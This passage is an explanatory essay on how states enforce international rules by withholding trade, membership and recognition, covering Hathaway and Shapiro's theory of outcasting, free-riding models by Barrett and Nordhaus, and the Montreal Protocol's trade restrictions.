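# Enforcing international rules through trade access and membership instead of force

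## Why international rules are hard to enforce, and what exclusion means

International law is the set of rules that states accept in their dealings with one another. Most of it comes from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which develops from what states regularly do because they believe they must. The rules cover subjects as different as the conduct of war, tariffs, endangered parrots and foreign mail. No institution can enforce them against a government the way a state enforces a contract against a company, where a court can order the company to pay and officials can seize its property if it refuses.

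International rules are hard to enforce partly because states are legally equal. No state has to obey another, and a state ordinarily takes on a treaty duty only by agreeing to it. States also have no common police. The founders of the United Nations meant to create something close to one through Article 43 of the UN Charter, which calls on members to sign agreements that put troops at the disposal of the Security Council, the body responsible for international peace. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) noted in *Outcasting* that no member had ever signed one. When the Council wanted force used against North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990, it turned to whichever states were willing to fight. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the arrangement is of little use against those five or their friends.

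### Public goods and free riding

The lack of an international police force matters little for some rules. A government knows that if it jails foreign diplomats, its own diplomats abroad can expect trouble. Rules are harder to enforce when they supply a public good, meaning a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. The ozone layer, for example, filters ultraviolet light for every country, including any country that keeps making the chemicals that destroy it. Such a country is free riding, because it enjoys the public good and leaves others to protect it.

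An invented example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose ten equal states share a polluted sea. Each can clean up its own discharge at a cost of 3, and each clean-up brings a gain of 1 to every one of the ten. If all ten clean up, each gains 10 and pays 3, ending 7 ahead. But a state that holds back while the other nine clean up gains 9 and pays nothing. Holding back is the better choice whatever the others do, because cleaning up costs a state 3 and returns only 1 to it. If every government reasons this way, nobody cleans up and all ten gain nothing, although each would have preferred an agreement to clean up.

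Suppose the nine can deny the holdout some other benefit. If that benefit is worth more than 2 to the holdout, joining becomes the better choice, since 9 minus anything above 2 is less than 7. Every scheme in which states use trade or membership to sustain a public good depends on some version of this calculation, though usually nobody knows the numbers very well.

The benefit withheld has to be a different one because retaliating in kind, the usual response to a broken agreement, fails for public goods. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that a government that tortures its own citizens will not stop because its neighbour starts torturing citizens too. Similarly, a state that responded to ozone destruction by destroying more ozone would damage the layer that protects its own people.

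### Austin's objection

Lawyers have long expressed the same worry as a doubt about whether international law is law at all. The classic statement comes from the English jurist John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). Austin defined a law, properly so called, as a command. A command requires a definite person or body that wants something done, threatens harm if people do not do it, and is able and willing to carry out the threat. He called the threatened harm a sanction. Commands become positive law, the law that jurists study, when they come from a sovereign, which is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else.

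Nations as a group fail this test because they are not a definite body that can issue a command, and because no person or assembly stands above them all. Austin therefore classed the law of nations, like morality, among rules set by general opinion. He thought states obeyed it because they feared provoking general hostility and suffering the harm that might follow. Many English jurists agreed, including Thomas Holland, who held the chair of international law at Oxford and conceded that it was "law only by courtesy".

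The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart later argued against much of this in *The Concept of Law*. He observed that custom counts as law inside states although nobody commands it. Legislators also pass statutes that apply to themselves, and people cannot command themselves. Constitutions limit the bodies that make law, so the United States has a legal system without a sovereign in Austin's sense. If American law is still law despite these features, they can hardly disqualify international law.

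Hart's reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer the practical complaint that John Bolton, later US national security adviser, made in 2000. Domestic law has a defined route to a remedy for a broken contract, he argued, and nothing "out there" does the same for a broken treaty. Austin's own account contains the beginning of an answer, because a state that fears general hostility fears a penalty that other states can impose on it. Austin had used this fear to demote international law, but in 1883 the Cambridge jurist E.C. Clark concluded from it that the displeasure of other states was enough to make international rules a practical law. Hathaway and Shapiro have since built a fuller theory, "outcasting", on the idea that excluding a rule-breaker from cooperation is itself a way to enforce law.

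### Exclusion and its three forms

Exclusion means denying a state trade, membership, recognition or another benefit of cooperation because it breaks or refuses a rule. The simplest case is international mail.

A letter sent overland across Europe passes through several countries, and the sender's government cannot move it once it has left home. A treaty of 1874 dealt with this by creating what is now the Universal Postal Union, whose members carry one another's mail. Each must forward mail in transit by the quickest routes it uses for its own. If a member refuses to do so, the others may stop exchanging mail with it. Postal conventions have contained a clause of this kind since 1920, and the 1947 version required a warning by telegraph first. The right remains in Article 4 of the convention printed in the Universal Postal Union's *Decisions of the 2025 Dubai Congress* (2025).

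Members of the postal union can cut off an offender's mail without using force or waiting for a court ruling. Members whose own letters the offender never delayed may join in, so the offender risks losing its mail service with the whole union, not only with the state it wronged. The penalty also matches the offence, since the offender loses the service it refused to others. Most importantly, states can withhold mail. A country with which nobody exchanges letters cannot free ride on the postal system, whereas no treaty can deny one country the protection of the ozone layer. However, the members also lose their own mail to and from the country they cut off.

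Where a rule has no such benefit built in, states have to borrow one from somewhere else. Three kinds do most of the work.

**Trade access** is permission to sell to, or buy from, other countries on ordinary terms. Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the assembly of members or its standing committee can recommend that members suspend trade with a state that breaks the convention. They withdraw the recommendation as soon as the state complies again. The World Trade Organization's penalty is a more limited form of exclusion, in which a state that wins a dispute may withdraw trade benefits from the loser.

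**Membership** is a seat in an organisation and whatever comes with it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, requires its members to respect the rule of law and human rights. If a member seriously violates that requirement, the Council's Committee of Ministers may suspend its right of representation and ask it to withdraw. If the member does not withdraw, the Committee may end its membership.

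**Recognition** is the act by which states accept an entity as a state, or a group as its government. The rulers of a territory that no state recognises will find it hard to sign treaties, join organisations or send ambassadors, even if they control it firmly. In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule, and the Security Council, in Resolution 216, called on all states not to recognise it. No state ever formally did, but South Africa kept trading with it, so a government can be denied recognition and still have access to trade.

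### Breaking a rule and never having joined

All three examples concern conduct, but states also exclude others simply for not being members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, provides for both kinds of exclusion. Its parties must ban trade in the listed chemicals with states that have not joined. A party that misses its obligations faces a separate procedure, which begins with discussion and can end in the suspension of its rights under the treaty, including its trading rights.

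Cutting off trade may have the same economic effect on a treaty member that breaks the rules as on a state that never joined, since in both cases a factory loses its foreign customers, but the justification differs. The member has broken a promise, and it agreed in advance to the procedure that follows. A state that never signed has promised nothing, so other states can only say that the treaty's benefits are for those who share its burdens. Hathaway and Shapiro's summary of *Outcasting* for the international law blog Opinio Juris describes states that refuse to join as "voluntary outcasts", because an international regime can take away only benefits it created. This fits the postal union well. It fits the Montreal Protocol less well, because countries traded the chemicals it restricts before the treaty existed, and a state that stayed out lost a trade it already had. The two sides disagree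 about, among other things, whether that counts as withholding a favour or as coercion.

The two kinds of exclusion also leave the target in different legal positions. A state that loses its vote in the World Health Organization for unpaid dues is still a member and still owes the money. By contrast, under the International Coffee Agreement of 2007, a member excluded by the governing council ceases to be a party ninety days later and has no further duties under the agreement. An organisation that expels a state for bad conduct therefore loses its legal authority over that conduct, which is a good reason to threaten expulsion more often than to use it.

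### What exclusion is not

Exclusion contrasts most clearly with armed force. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 enforced the ban on taking another state's territory by destroying an army. Exclusion changes only how others deal with the target country, without physically harming its territory or people. But a country that cannot sell its main export may still suffer badly, and the people who suffer may have had no say in the conduct that led to the penalty.

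Sanctions that a government imposes for foreign-policy ends are harder to separate from exclusion, because both look the same to a customs officer. When Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States and the Netherlands in October 1973, they wanted to change those countries' policy towards Israel, not to enforce a rule that the two countries had accepted or that applied equally to everyone. A workable test is whether a stated rule sets in advance what triggers the penalty and what ends it. Unlike the oil embargo, the postal clause meets this test, so it counts as exclusion.

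UN Security Council sanctions can both enforce rules and carry out the policy of the Council's strongest members, to degrees that vary by case. In 1992 the Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya to make it cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners. It lifted them in 2003, after Libya had surrendered the suspects for trial. Hathaway and Shapiro count this as exclusion in support of law, and the UN Charter does oblige states to carry out such orders. But the Council decides case by case, and it may act whenever it finds a threat to peace, even if it has not found that the target broke a particular rule.

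### Two meanings of "binding"

The word "binding" causes much confusion in this field. Lawyers use it to mean that a state has accepted a legal duty and does wrong by breaking it. Economists and political scientists more often care whether a state loses anything by breaking the rule. A rule can be binding in either sense without the other. A human rights treaty with no organisation that could expel violators creates real legal duties, but a state may lose nothing material by ignoring them. Conversely, a state that has not joined CITES has no duties under it, but its exporters cannot sell a listed species to a member country unless they present papers equivalent to those that members use.

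Exclusion penalises countries for breaking rules they have accepted or, in the case of outsiders, for not following rules they never accepted. Supporters and critics mostly agree on this description but disagree about four practical matters.

The loss from exclusion has to be large enough, which in the ten-state example meant more than 2. An economy with a big home market or other customers may lose much less than that.

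Members must also be willing to carry out the exclusion. Cutting off a trading partner hurts the state that does it, and every member would prefer to leave it to the others, so enforcement has a free-riding problem too. Hathaway and Shapiro also point to the opposite danger, that a government may look for violations as an excuse to impose a tariff because domestic firms that compete with imports welcome one.

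A state that wants to join an organisation or gain recognition has a strong incentive to meet the conditions beforehand. Once it has joined an organisation, the other members can exclude it only by expelling it, which is a far bigger step than refusing to admit it. A government that knows this may become less careful about keeping its promises.

The last concern is fairness, mainly that states will exclude weak countries for offences they overlook in powerful ones. A reader raised this in a comment on Hathaway and Shapiro's blog post, asking whether they thought the United States should have been thrown out of the postal union for invading Iraq, or whether such treatment was reserved for countries like Kenya, which had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who was wanted by the International Criminal Court. The postal clause covers only the refusal of transit, so an invasion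 would not trigger it, but the concern does not depend on that clause.

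## The argument that exclusion is a form of law enforcement

Hart's criticisms defeated Austin's idea that law consists of a sovereign's commands, but a critic can give up that idea and still deny that international law is law. Hathaway and Shapiro begin *Outcasting* by building this stronger objection on the critics' behalf. The critic now requires only that a legal system's own officials enforce its rules, by physical force if nothing else works. They call this the Modern State Conception, because it uses the police and prisons of a modern country as the test for every legal system. The World Trade Organization fails the test because it has no police and because it leaves retaliation to whichever government won the dispute.

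They then define enforcement through what they call an enforcement chain, whose first link is a rule such as "pay to park here." If a driver doesn't pay, another rule makes him owe a fine. If he ignores the fine, further rules address other people, so that his employer must deduct the money from his wages or the police may seize his car. On the Modern State Conception, a chain counts as law enforcement only if some later link allows officials to use force on the offender or his property. Many drivers pay because they consider the rule fair, which is consistent with the conception because it requires only that officials be able to use force, whatever people's reasons for obeying.

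Many defenders of international law have replied that law can exist without enforcement. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels with a legislature and courts but no police, because the angels always obey. Hathaway and Shapiro find the example persuasive but don't rely on it, because many readers distrust their own intuitions about angels. They grant for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement, and dispute only who must enforce it and how. Frederick Schauer's later book *The Force of Law* partly supports this caution. According to *How to Explain Things with Force*, a review in the *Harvard Law Review*, Schauer accepts that law without coercion is possible in theory but finds coercion everywhere in practice.

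### Iceland and the medieval Church

Given that concession, Hathaway and Shapiro need examples of real legal systems that enforced their rules without officials using force. Their first is medieval Iceland, whose national assembly, the Allthing, began meeting in 930 and served as both legislature and court. Until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64, the island governed itself without police, an army or public prosecutors.

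A victim who wanted justice had to sue. A defendant who lost a minor case owed a fine of three marks. If he didn't pay, he became a lesser outlaw, which meant three years' banishment and the loss of his property. A lesser outlaw who refused to leave became a full outlaw, exiled for life, and anyone could kill him without penalty. People who sheltered him risked outlawry too. In a harsh country where few could survive alone, losing a farm and the neighbours' help was a serious threat.

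The Catholic Church had a far more elaborate system. By the thirteenth century its courts ran from the bishop's officials up to the pope, but they could not sentence anyone to death or use force on a person who resisted their judgments. Their main weapon was excommunication. The minor form barred an offender from the sacraments, and the major form also forbade everyone else to talk, eat or do business with him. Before excommunicating someone, a court had to give him a warning, a hearing and written reasons.

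Neither system was free of violence. In Iceland the person who had won the lawsuit had a duty to kill a full outlaw, so the example shows that private people can enforce law, but it is poor evidence that law can work without force. Church courts could hand a stubborn offender to the secular ruler. In England a bishop could ask royal officials to imprison someone who had been excommunicate for forty days, and they did so without examining the case. But Hathaway and Shapiro point out that this option existed only in some countries and only from about the start of the thirteenth century. Louis IX of France refused such requests. The Church is therefore better evidence that law can work without force, though many historians think it excommunicated so many people, often over trifles, that the penalty had lost much of its effect by the Reformation.

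Hathaway and Shapiro argue that modern states still use arrangements like these medieval ones. The Clean Air Act, a U.S. federal law, leaves much of its enforcement to the states. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, and he complied although the Court had no troops. If he did so because he feared impeachment, they argue, then the threat of losing his office enforced the law. They add that Icelanders were proud of having no king, and that the Church thought physical punishment would stain its spiritual mission, so neither saw the lack of police as a defect.

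Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro conclude that enforcement can differ from the modern state's in who carries it out and whether it uses force. In what they call internal outcasting, an organisation itself excludes a member without force, as when the World Health Assembly takes away a non-paying member's vote. In external outcasting, outsiders such as other governments do the excluding. Hathaway and Shapiro claim that external outcasting is the main way international law is enforced.

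### Five choices in designing an exclusion

States can arrange external outcasting in different ways, and Hathaway and Shapiro argue that each choice answers a practical problem.

Rules can either allow members to exclude an offender or require them to. Because exclusion also hurts the members that impose it, many will hold back if they have a choice. Requiring them to act solves this problem. The main example is the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Libya in 1992, which bound every state. In November 1993 the Council also required states to freeze Libyan government funds. In August 1998 it threatened further measures unless the two men accused of the bombing over Lockerbie, Scotland, arrived in the Netherlands for trial.

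Hathaway and Shapiro contrast Libya with South Africa, where the Council's arms embargo over apartheid was voluntary from 1963 until 1977. Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions in 1963 but were content to abstain on a voluntary measure, so compulsion may work better but is harder to agree on. The comparison doesn't prove much about effectiveness, because Libya took more than six years to hand over the suspects, and ending apartheid was a far bigger concession than surrendering two men. Hathaway and Shapiro also cite Libya's 13 per cent growth in 2003 as a sign of recovery from the sanctions, although the Council lifted them only in September of that year.

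Libya also shows why it matters whether only injured states may exclude an offender or other states may join them. One airliner came down in Scotland, and the other was lost over Chad and Niger. If only Britain, Chad and Niger had imposed sanctions, they would probably have put little pressure on Libya.

Members must also decide whether to withhold the same kind of benefit that the offender denied them. When the rule supplies a public good, they need a different benefit to withhold and may create one, as the Montreal Protocol did with trading rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't making weapons. It also provides training, equipment and expert help with nuclear energy to countries that accept inspection. In June 1994 its board suspended this help to North Korea. The country tested a nuclear weapon twelve years later, so the help was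 evidently not valuable enough to stop it.

The remaining choices guard against members using exclusion too readily, as when a government wants an excuse to protect its own industries. Members can require a ruling by an authoritative body before anyone acts. This filters out pretexts, gives tempers time to cool, and makes the offender less likely to see the penalty as a new wrong and retaliate. Members can also limit the penalty to the harm done. This is easier when the penalty is of the same kind as the offence, because nobody has to work out, for example, how much lost trade is equivalent to a war crime.

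### Eight regimes out of thirty-two

Five choices with two options each give 32 possible combinations, and Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight. These are five of them, as they classify them:

| Regime | Must members exclude? | Ruling first? | Same kind of benefit? | Limited to the harm done? | Who may exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures under customary law | No | No | Yes | Yes | Injured state |
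| World Trade Organization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Injured state |
| International Coffee Agreement | No | Yes | Yes | No | All members |
| CITES permit rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | All members |
| Compulsory UN sanctions | Yes | Yes | No | No | All UN members |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. In 1978 an American airline began moving its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London. France said this broke the two countries' air agreement, and sent one American flight back to London without letting anyone off. The United States responded by ordering French airlines to file their flight schedules, which partly suspended their rights under the agreement. It dropped the order once both governments accepted arbitration. The American response concerned the same routes as the French action and was roughly equal to it. The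 World Trade Organization's system is nearly the same, except that a ruling must come before any countermeasure.

The coffee agreement works differently because no single member could do much by withholding its cooperation. The governing council can exclude a member only after finding that the member's breach seriously impairs the agreement.

The CITES permit rule requires every member to turn back undocumented specimens without waiting for a ruling. Letting every state enforce a rule this way would usually be dangerous, because states unharmed by a violation could use it as a pretext to start a round of retaliation. The risk is smaller under CITES because the standards are public and technical, and the only penalty is that the shipment is refused.

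Some of the 24 missing combinations are missing for good reason. Hathaway and Shapiro found no regime that requires exclusion but only by injured states, presumably because a state with a real grievance seldom needs an order to respond. But they seem to have overlooked the type that the postal union represents, in which uninjured members may join in the exclusion without a ruling. They don't place the union among the eight, and they name the CITES permit rule as the only regime they found that lets third parties act without a ruling. They say their survey is not exhaustive.

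A more serious problem is that two of the eight types stretch the idea of exclusion. One is arbitration and litigation against states. An American company, Metalclad, won $16.6 million from Mexico under the North American Free Trade Agreement after a Mexican town refused it a permit for a hazardous-waste landfill. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting because Mexico lost its usual immunity from being sued. But Mexico had given up that immunity by signing the agreement, before it broke any rule, and its penalty was having to pay money. They treat the International Criminal Court similarly, arguing that a state loses its exclusive right to try atrocities if it fails to prosecute them. If every loss of a legal advantage counts as exclusion, it is hard to see which non-violent penalties would not count. Without these two, the theory still covers six types, including all those in the table.

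### The limits that Hathaway and Shapiro accept

Exclusion can take away only the benefits a state gets from cooperation. In 2011 Burma, then under a military-dominated government and heavy sanctions, was so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. For the same reason, exclusion usually becomes a stronger penalty as more states take part in the international regime. Exclusion can also endanger the regime, because each use suspends the cooperation it is supposed to restore, and too many exclusions could make the regime collapse.

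Exclusion also favours strong states. The more a state contributes to a group, the more the others lose by shutting it out, and they may prefer to overlook its violations. Small states have the most trouble where only the injured party may retaliate. Antigua won the right to retaliate against the United States over internet gambling, but by 2011 it had not done so, and more than half its imports came from the United States. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that exclusion did not create this inequality, and that shared institutions sometimes reduce it.

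Finally, exclusion is non-violent, so an offender may ignore it. Exclusion works without any force behind it when others must act to supply the benefit, but it is weaker when the target needs only permission. A government can recall its ambassador or refuse to buy another country's oil without the target's cooperation. But MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, requires port states to stop a substandard tanker from sailing until its owners repair it. The crew might sail anyway, and the port would then have to use force to keep the ship there.

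### Which criticisms damage the theory

Opinio Juris held an online symposium on the article in November 2011, and the *Yale Law Journal Online* also published responses. Some replies accepted the central claim. Kleinfeld (2011), in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*, thought the idea that exclusion is a form of legal enforcement was both original and true. Bass (2011), in *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting*, agreed that international law should count as law.

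*The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018), a response in *Global Constitutionalism* to Hathaway and Shapiro's book *The Internationalists*, disputes that the idea of outcasting is original. It argues that states have long known the practice as reprisals or self-help and now call it countermeasures. This does little harm to the theory that exclusion is a normal way to enforce law, since a long history supports it. The 2011 article had already listed countermeasures as the simplest type of outcasting. It added that outcasting can also be compulsory, can involve third parties and need not break any obligation, as when a state refuses trade it never promised. The 2018 article's other point, that such measures must come under international control, is stronger, because with countermeasures the state that claims to be the victim also decides whether anyone wronged it.

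Peter Spiro, in Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting*, suggests that outcasting may explain treaty regimes without being a general theory of international law. He points out that much international rule-making now happens outside treaties, for instance in corporate codes of conduct, where there is often no formal membership to lose. Individuals convicted by the International Criminal Court go to real prisons, which are a central feature of the Modern State Conception. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II*, agreed that they treat states as sovereign but rejected the conclusions that opponents of international law draw from this. Their reply doesn't settle how much the theory covers, and Spiro's claim about its scope looks right. His objection does little to weaken the theory for treaties that control trade or membership,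 which are the cases it fits best.

Spiro also remarks that organisations rarely expel anyone. Hathaway and Shapiro inherited from the Modern State Conception a test that requires only that a penalty exist, so a treaty with an expulsion clause that nobody has ever used can pass it. They have a good case that exclusion is a kind of law enforcement, but it does not follow that exclusion works often or well.

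Miguel Maduro, a scholar of European Union law, makes the most damaging criticism in *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, published on Opinio Juris. He asks readers to imagine a country that replaced its police with the kind of outcasting used in international law. He says nobody would want to live there, even if it worked, because enforcement would depend on who the offender was, and people expect law to apply predictably and to everyone. He accepts that international law is law but doubts that it forms a legal order.

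Hathaway and Shapiro care whether international law is law because they think legal systems can earn a respect that other institutions can't. They concede that exclusion favours strong states, and if its penalties fall mainly on weak ones, that respect is harder to justify. They could answer that domestic law also treats rich and poor defendants differently. But a domestic court can jail a rich defendant without the consent of his business partners, whereas excluding a strong state depends on its trading partners agreeing to take part.

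Maduro also disputes their claim that international law leaves sovereignty intact because it can withdraw only benefits it created. In his view, exclusion hurts because countries already depend on one another. A state that stays outside is still affected by the others' decisions but has no say in them. This is a further reason to doubt that such states are "voluntary outcasts". It also strengthens the claim that exclusion is a form of enforcement, since Maduro expects exclusion to become more powerful as countries grow more interdependent. He is not sure this is welcome, because more effective penalties would make their unequal application harder to accept.

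## The argument that trade penalties stop free riding

Even if exclusion counts as law enforcement, a government will normally give in only when the penalty costs more than obeying the rule. The economists Scott Barrett of Columbia University and William Nordhaus of Yale have done the best-known work on when that happens. Both study environmental treaties, which usually supply public goods, and conclude that such treaties will achieve little unless staying out is costly.

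### Why agreements without penalties stay small or shallow

An agreement can last without penalties if it is small enough that the other members would stop acting if one left. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a case in which acting costs a state 5 and each state's action is worth 2 to every state. If two states acted, each would get 4 at a cost of 5, so neither would act. If three acted, each would get 6, for a net gain of 1. Their pact is stable because if one left, the other two would stop acting and all three would lose that gain. A pact of four is unstable because if one left, the other three would keep acting, and the state that left would get 6 at no cost instead of a net gain of 3. With these numbers, the stable pact has three members whether the world has five states or two hundred.

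*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) finds that coalitions without penalties stay small when countries choose how much to do as well as whether to join. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. He measures effort by a carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide that a country's firms emit. A country acting alone sets a price that reflects only the harm to itself. If ten equal countries all do this, the price is a tenth of what would be best for the world. Two countries that cooperate count the harm to both, so they double their price. As more countries join, the members' price rises further above what each would choose alone. Each member then saves more by leaving, and the others would reduce their own efforts only a little in response. Under Nordhaus's assumptions, the ten countries end up in five pairs, and the average price is a fifth of the best one.

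A treaty can also keep every country in by requiring almost nothing. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and demand a large change in their behaviour, all at the same time. Nearly every country joined the 1992 UN climate convention and every member complied, but it obliged nobody to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did oblige industrialised countries to cut theirs, by about 5 per cent on average. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but was 30 per cent over its target in 2005. Barrett argues that China and India joined only because Kyoto set no limits for them.

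As a penalty, Kyoto required a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country also had to consent to its limit for that period, so an offender could insist on one generous enough to cancel out the penalty. A tougher penalty might not have helped either. Barrett warns that governments facing real punishment may ask for weaker limits or stay out of the treaty.

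### How a penalty changes a state's choice

In another example with ten equal states, acting costs a state 5 and gives every state, including itself, 1. If all ten act, each gains 5 overall, but any one of them would be 4 better off not acting, whatever the others do.

Now suppose that the states that act form an agreement, and that each member restricts trade with every outsider. Each restriction costs the outsider 0.8. A state deciding whether to join counts how many of the other nine have already joined. Call that number *k*. If the state joins, it pays 5, gains 1 from its own action and escapes penalties worth 0.8*k*. Joining therefore pays when 1 + 0.8*k* is at least 5, which means when *k* is 5 or more. (At exactly 5 the state breaks even.)

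Restricting trade usually hurts both sides, so suppose also that a member loses 0.2 for each outsider it penalises. A state that joins must help penalise the 9 − *k* states still outside, which raises its costs to 5 + 0.2(9 − *k*). Joining is then worthwhile only when *k* is 6 or more. The table shows the state's net result for several values of *k*.

| Other members (*k*) | State stays out | State joins, penalising is free | State joins, penalising costs 0.2 per outsider |
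|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −5.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |

This leaves two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, a state that joined alone would lose 5.8, so nobody does. If all nine others have joined, a state that stays out ends up with 1.8 instead of 5, so everybody stays in and no state faces a penalty. The penalties change each state's preference from holding back whatever the others do to doing what most of the others do. That makes cooperation much easier to achieve, though the ten states could still get stuck with nobody joining.

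Requiring a minimum number of ratifications helps states reach the point at which joining is better than staying out. Suppose an agreement among ten states takes effect only when six have ratified it. A state that ratifies early risks nothing, because it has no duties until the sixth ratification. Once the agreement takes effect, each of the remaining four states faces trade penalties from six members and does better by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg found that student volunteers in a laboratory also coordinated more reliably under such a rule. The rule doesn't guarantee success, since six governments must still be persuaded to ratify.

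The argument so far assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against the penalties. If they do, and each trade conflict lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.8, the threshold in the ten-state example rises to 7, because a state that joins early enters a conflict with every state still outside. Barrett and Dannenberg show that with retaliation the threshold is always more than half of the other states. A government that does not know what the others will do, and thinks each is as likely to join as not, will therefore find it safer to stay out.

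Real states also differ in what they stand to lose. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. For some levels of demand and damage, the threat of an embargo stabilised a worldwide agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

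### Penalties for non-membership and border adjustments

A country that makes its own steelmakers pay for their carbon emissions may charge importers of steel the same amount per ton of carbon. This charge, called a border adjustment, is not a penalty for staying outside an agreement, because it applies whatever treaties the exporter's government has signed. Its main purpose is to prevent leakage, the movement of polluting production to countries that don't charge for emissions.

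Barrett points out that countries can still free ride under a border adjustment, because the charge affects only the emissions from producing goods that cross a border. Nordhaus gives the example of American coal-fired power stations. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a foreign charge on the carbon in that electricity would hardly affect the power stations. A penalty for non-membership can fall on all of an outsider's exports, and it ends when the outsider joins. It can therefore be made large enough to change the government's decision. In simulations by the economist Ahmad Lashkaripour in *What Is a Climate Club?*, border taxes alone achieve 3.4 per cent of the ideal worldwide cut in emissions, while a club with penalties achieves 33 to 68 per cent.

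A membership penalty is also much easier to administer than a border adjustment, because customs officers need to know only a shipment's country of origin, not the emissions behind it. Barrett notes that emissions may differ greatly even between identical products from the same country, depending on where each factory gets its electricity. But under a membership penalty, a clean factory in a non-member country pays as much as a dirty one, which seems unfair if the aim is to tax pollution. Nordhaus accepts this because his aim is to get governments to join.

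### Nordhaus's climate club and tariffs that pay

In Nordhaus's climate club, members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 a ton. Each could reach it through a tax, tradable permits or a mix of the two. Members would put a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members. Very poor countries would be exempt until their incomes rose.

Nordhaus prefers a single carbon price to a separate emission limit for each country because it gives governments less to fight over. Dividing a fixed total among countries is like dividing a cake by majority vote. If three countries agree to take 100 units each, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal.

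He relies on a tariff because it can benefit the country that imposes it. When a large economy taxes imports, foreign sellers usually cut their prices somewhat to keep customers, so they bear part of the tax while the importing government collects all the revenue. A modest tariff can therefore leave the importing country better off overall, although a high one will not. A ban on imports brings in no revenue, and buyers must go without the goods or pay more for them elsewhere.

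In the ten-state example, if a member gains 0.2 for each outsider it penalises, instead of losing 0.2, the threshold falls from 6 to 4. The penalty is also easier to sustain, because members make money from their own tariffs, so none is tempted to leave the work to the others.

Nordhaus's figures for the United States suggest how much this gain matters. He assumes a $25 carbon price, a 4 per cent tariff and a club that all other high-income countries have joined. Without the tariff, the United States would be $7 billion a year better off outside the club and $1.2 billion worse off inside it, compared with a world where nobody cut emissions. With the tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion outside and gain $35.5 billion inside. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by putting tariffs on the remaining outsiders, while escaping the other members' tariffs is worth $15.6 billion.

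The gain from levying tariffs shrinks as the club grows and disappears when everyone has joined, so it is most useful for getting a club started. Once the club is large, members stay mainly because they would lose by being left outside.

The example also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes that governments first amend international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Governments refrain from raising tariffs because they expect others to retaliate, so Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. I find their argument stronger, particularly for large economies, because nobody can easily make the United States or China keep such a promise.

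Trade penalties may also weaken cooperation on trade itself. The fear of a tariff war already helps keep tariffs low, and using the same threat to enforce a second agreement may make it less effective for both. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, found that if a government treats trade and the environment as independent concerns, linking them improves cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Nordhaus presents his club as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and says that governments should adopt one only if the climate benefits justify the danger to open trade.

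### The Montreal Protocol

Several environmental treaties restrict trade with outsiders. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, lists the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Barrett uses the Montreal Protocol as his model of a treaty that works. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987, after scientists linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to the loss of ozone. At the time, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

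The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this minimum participation rule as a way to get countries past the threshold, like the six ratifications in the ten-state example.

*Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the original trade rules, gave parties one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, the rules also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties.

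Other parties faced a subtler restriction on exports. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could make extra CFCs for sale abroad without using up its consumption allowance. Under the treaty text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), exports to non-parties could no longer be subtracted from 1993. After that date, every ton a party sold to a non-party counted against its own consumption allowance.

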